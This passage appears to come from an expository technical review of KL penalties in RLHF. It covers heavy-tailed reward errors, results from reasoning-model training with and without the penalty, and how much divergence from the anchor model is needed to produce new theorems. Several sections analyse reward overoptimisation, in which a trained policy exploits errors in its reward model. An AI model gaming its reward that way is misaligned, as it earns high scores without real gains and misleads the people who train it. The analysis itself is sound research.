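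*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports results more favourable to the KL penalty. Training with the penalty stayed stable at a learning rate that caused rapid overoptimisation in a method that only rewards variety. But distance from the anchor did not predict when that method would fail. At similar distances, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely, while a smaller and a larger model did not immediately collapse.

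### Reward errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed scores, described earlier, is most worrying when the heavy tail comes from errors in the score. Let the score be U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error.

A policy can raise its average score by about c if a fraction c/t of its answers score above some high level t. If the anchor exceeds t with probability F(t), the KL divergence needed is at most about

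(c/t) ln( 1/F(t) )

For a light tail such as F(t) = e^(−t), this equals c nats at every t, but for a heavy tail such as the earlier 1/t², it shrinks toward zero as t grows.

When the error has a heavy tail, the average true value V stays close to the anchor's, provided that V itself has a light tail. The policy behaves like the anchor in almost all its answers, and the few others have enormous errors.

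If the error X has light tails and is independent of the true value V, part of the gain in score is real, because a very high total most likely combines a fairly high V with a fairly high X. For example, if V and X are both normal with the same variance, half of any increase in the score is an increase in true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, weakening the penalty can raise the average of V without limit if V itself has no upper limit.

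It matters whether the reward's errors are independent of true value. In one of their counterexamples, the reward is wrong only on answers of middling quality. The errors have light tails and average zero, but the highest scores all go to middling answers, so selecting for higher and higher scores eventually brings no gain in true value.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores that one model gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but writing the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search could not cover all sequences, so rarer and larger errors may exist. Because the tails looked light, Kwa and colleagues think the overoptimisation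 that Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on an answer's true value.

Rewards that only mark answers right or wrong avoid this problem, but trading profits have no maximum, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for some heavy tails, limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the score from growing without bound.

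### Reasoning models with and without the penalty

Published methods for training models to reason differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combines a reward for correct answers with a KL penalty toward the base model. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, drops the penalty. Its designers argue that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. They also replace the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which leaves fewer scoring errors for the model to exploit.

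Small experiments give mixed results on removing the penalty:

- In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster at first without the penalty. It then moved further from the reference model, lost earlier knowledge and got worse. The version with the penalty continued to improve.
- In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed. A weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.
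- In *SpatialThinker* (2025), a weight of 0.01 gave better overall results than either no penalty or a chi-squared one.
- In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), training a model with 1.7 billion parameters remained stable without the penalty. The researchers infer that it stayed fairly close to the base model, but stable training is only indirect evidence of that.

These experiments tested whether the penalty helps training, not whether it keeps a model's abilities human. Weights this small could hardly do that. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the anchor's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/λ), which is about 10^43 at λ = 0.01. It would almost always solve a problem that the anchor solves once in 10^40 attempts. Real algorithms often rescale rewards, which changes this factor. In practice, a more important limit is that training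 can only reinforce correct answers that the model produces, and it would never produce one that rare by chance.

### New theorems

Language models that were first trained to imitate human text now prove theorems that no person had proved, and have solved famous problems that had been open for decades. Learning from human text therefore doesn't limit a model to what the people who wrote it could do.

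Some training recipes, such as DAPO, have no KL penalty and others give it very little weight, so these proofs don't show that a strong penalty would fail. They also don't show that the models have moved far from human writing. If the anchor would write a particular proof once in 10^12 attempts, a model that writes it every time needs a divergence of only 27.6 nats from the anchor. Over a proof of 10,000 tokens, that averages less than 0.003 nats per token, so each step could look like something a mathematician would write.

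A system can also find such a proof without changing the model. If it draws 10^12 answers from the anchor and a proof checker picks any correct one, it has a 63% chance of success. The system as a whole diverges from the anchor by at most 26.6 nats, by the best-of-n formula, but a penalty applied while training the model doesn't restrict this selection.

A model would be superhuman if it could prove new theorems faster, or across more fields, than any one person can. Proving a new theorem isn't enough to make it superhuman, since mathematicians do that all the time and a perfect imitation of them would too. A developer could test how much a KL penalty limits superhuman ability by training the same model with several values of λ, then comparing the versions by which problems they solve and how far they diverge in total from the pretrained model.
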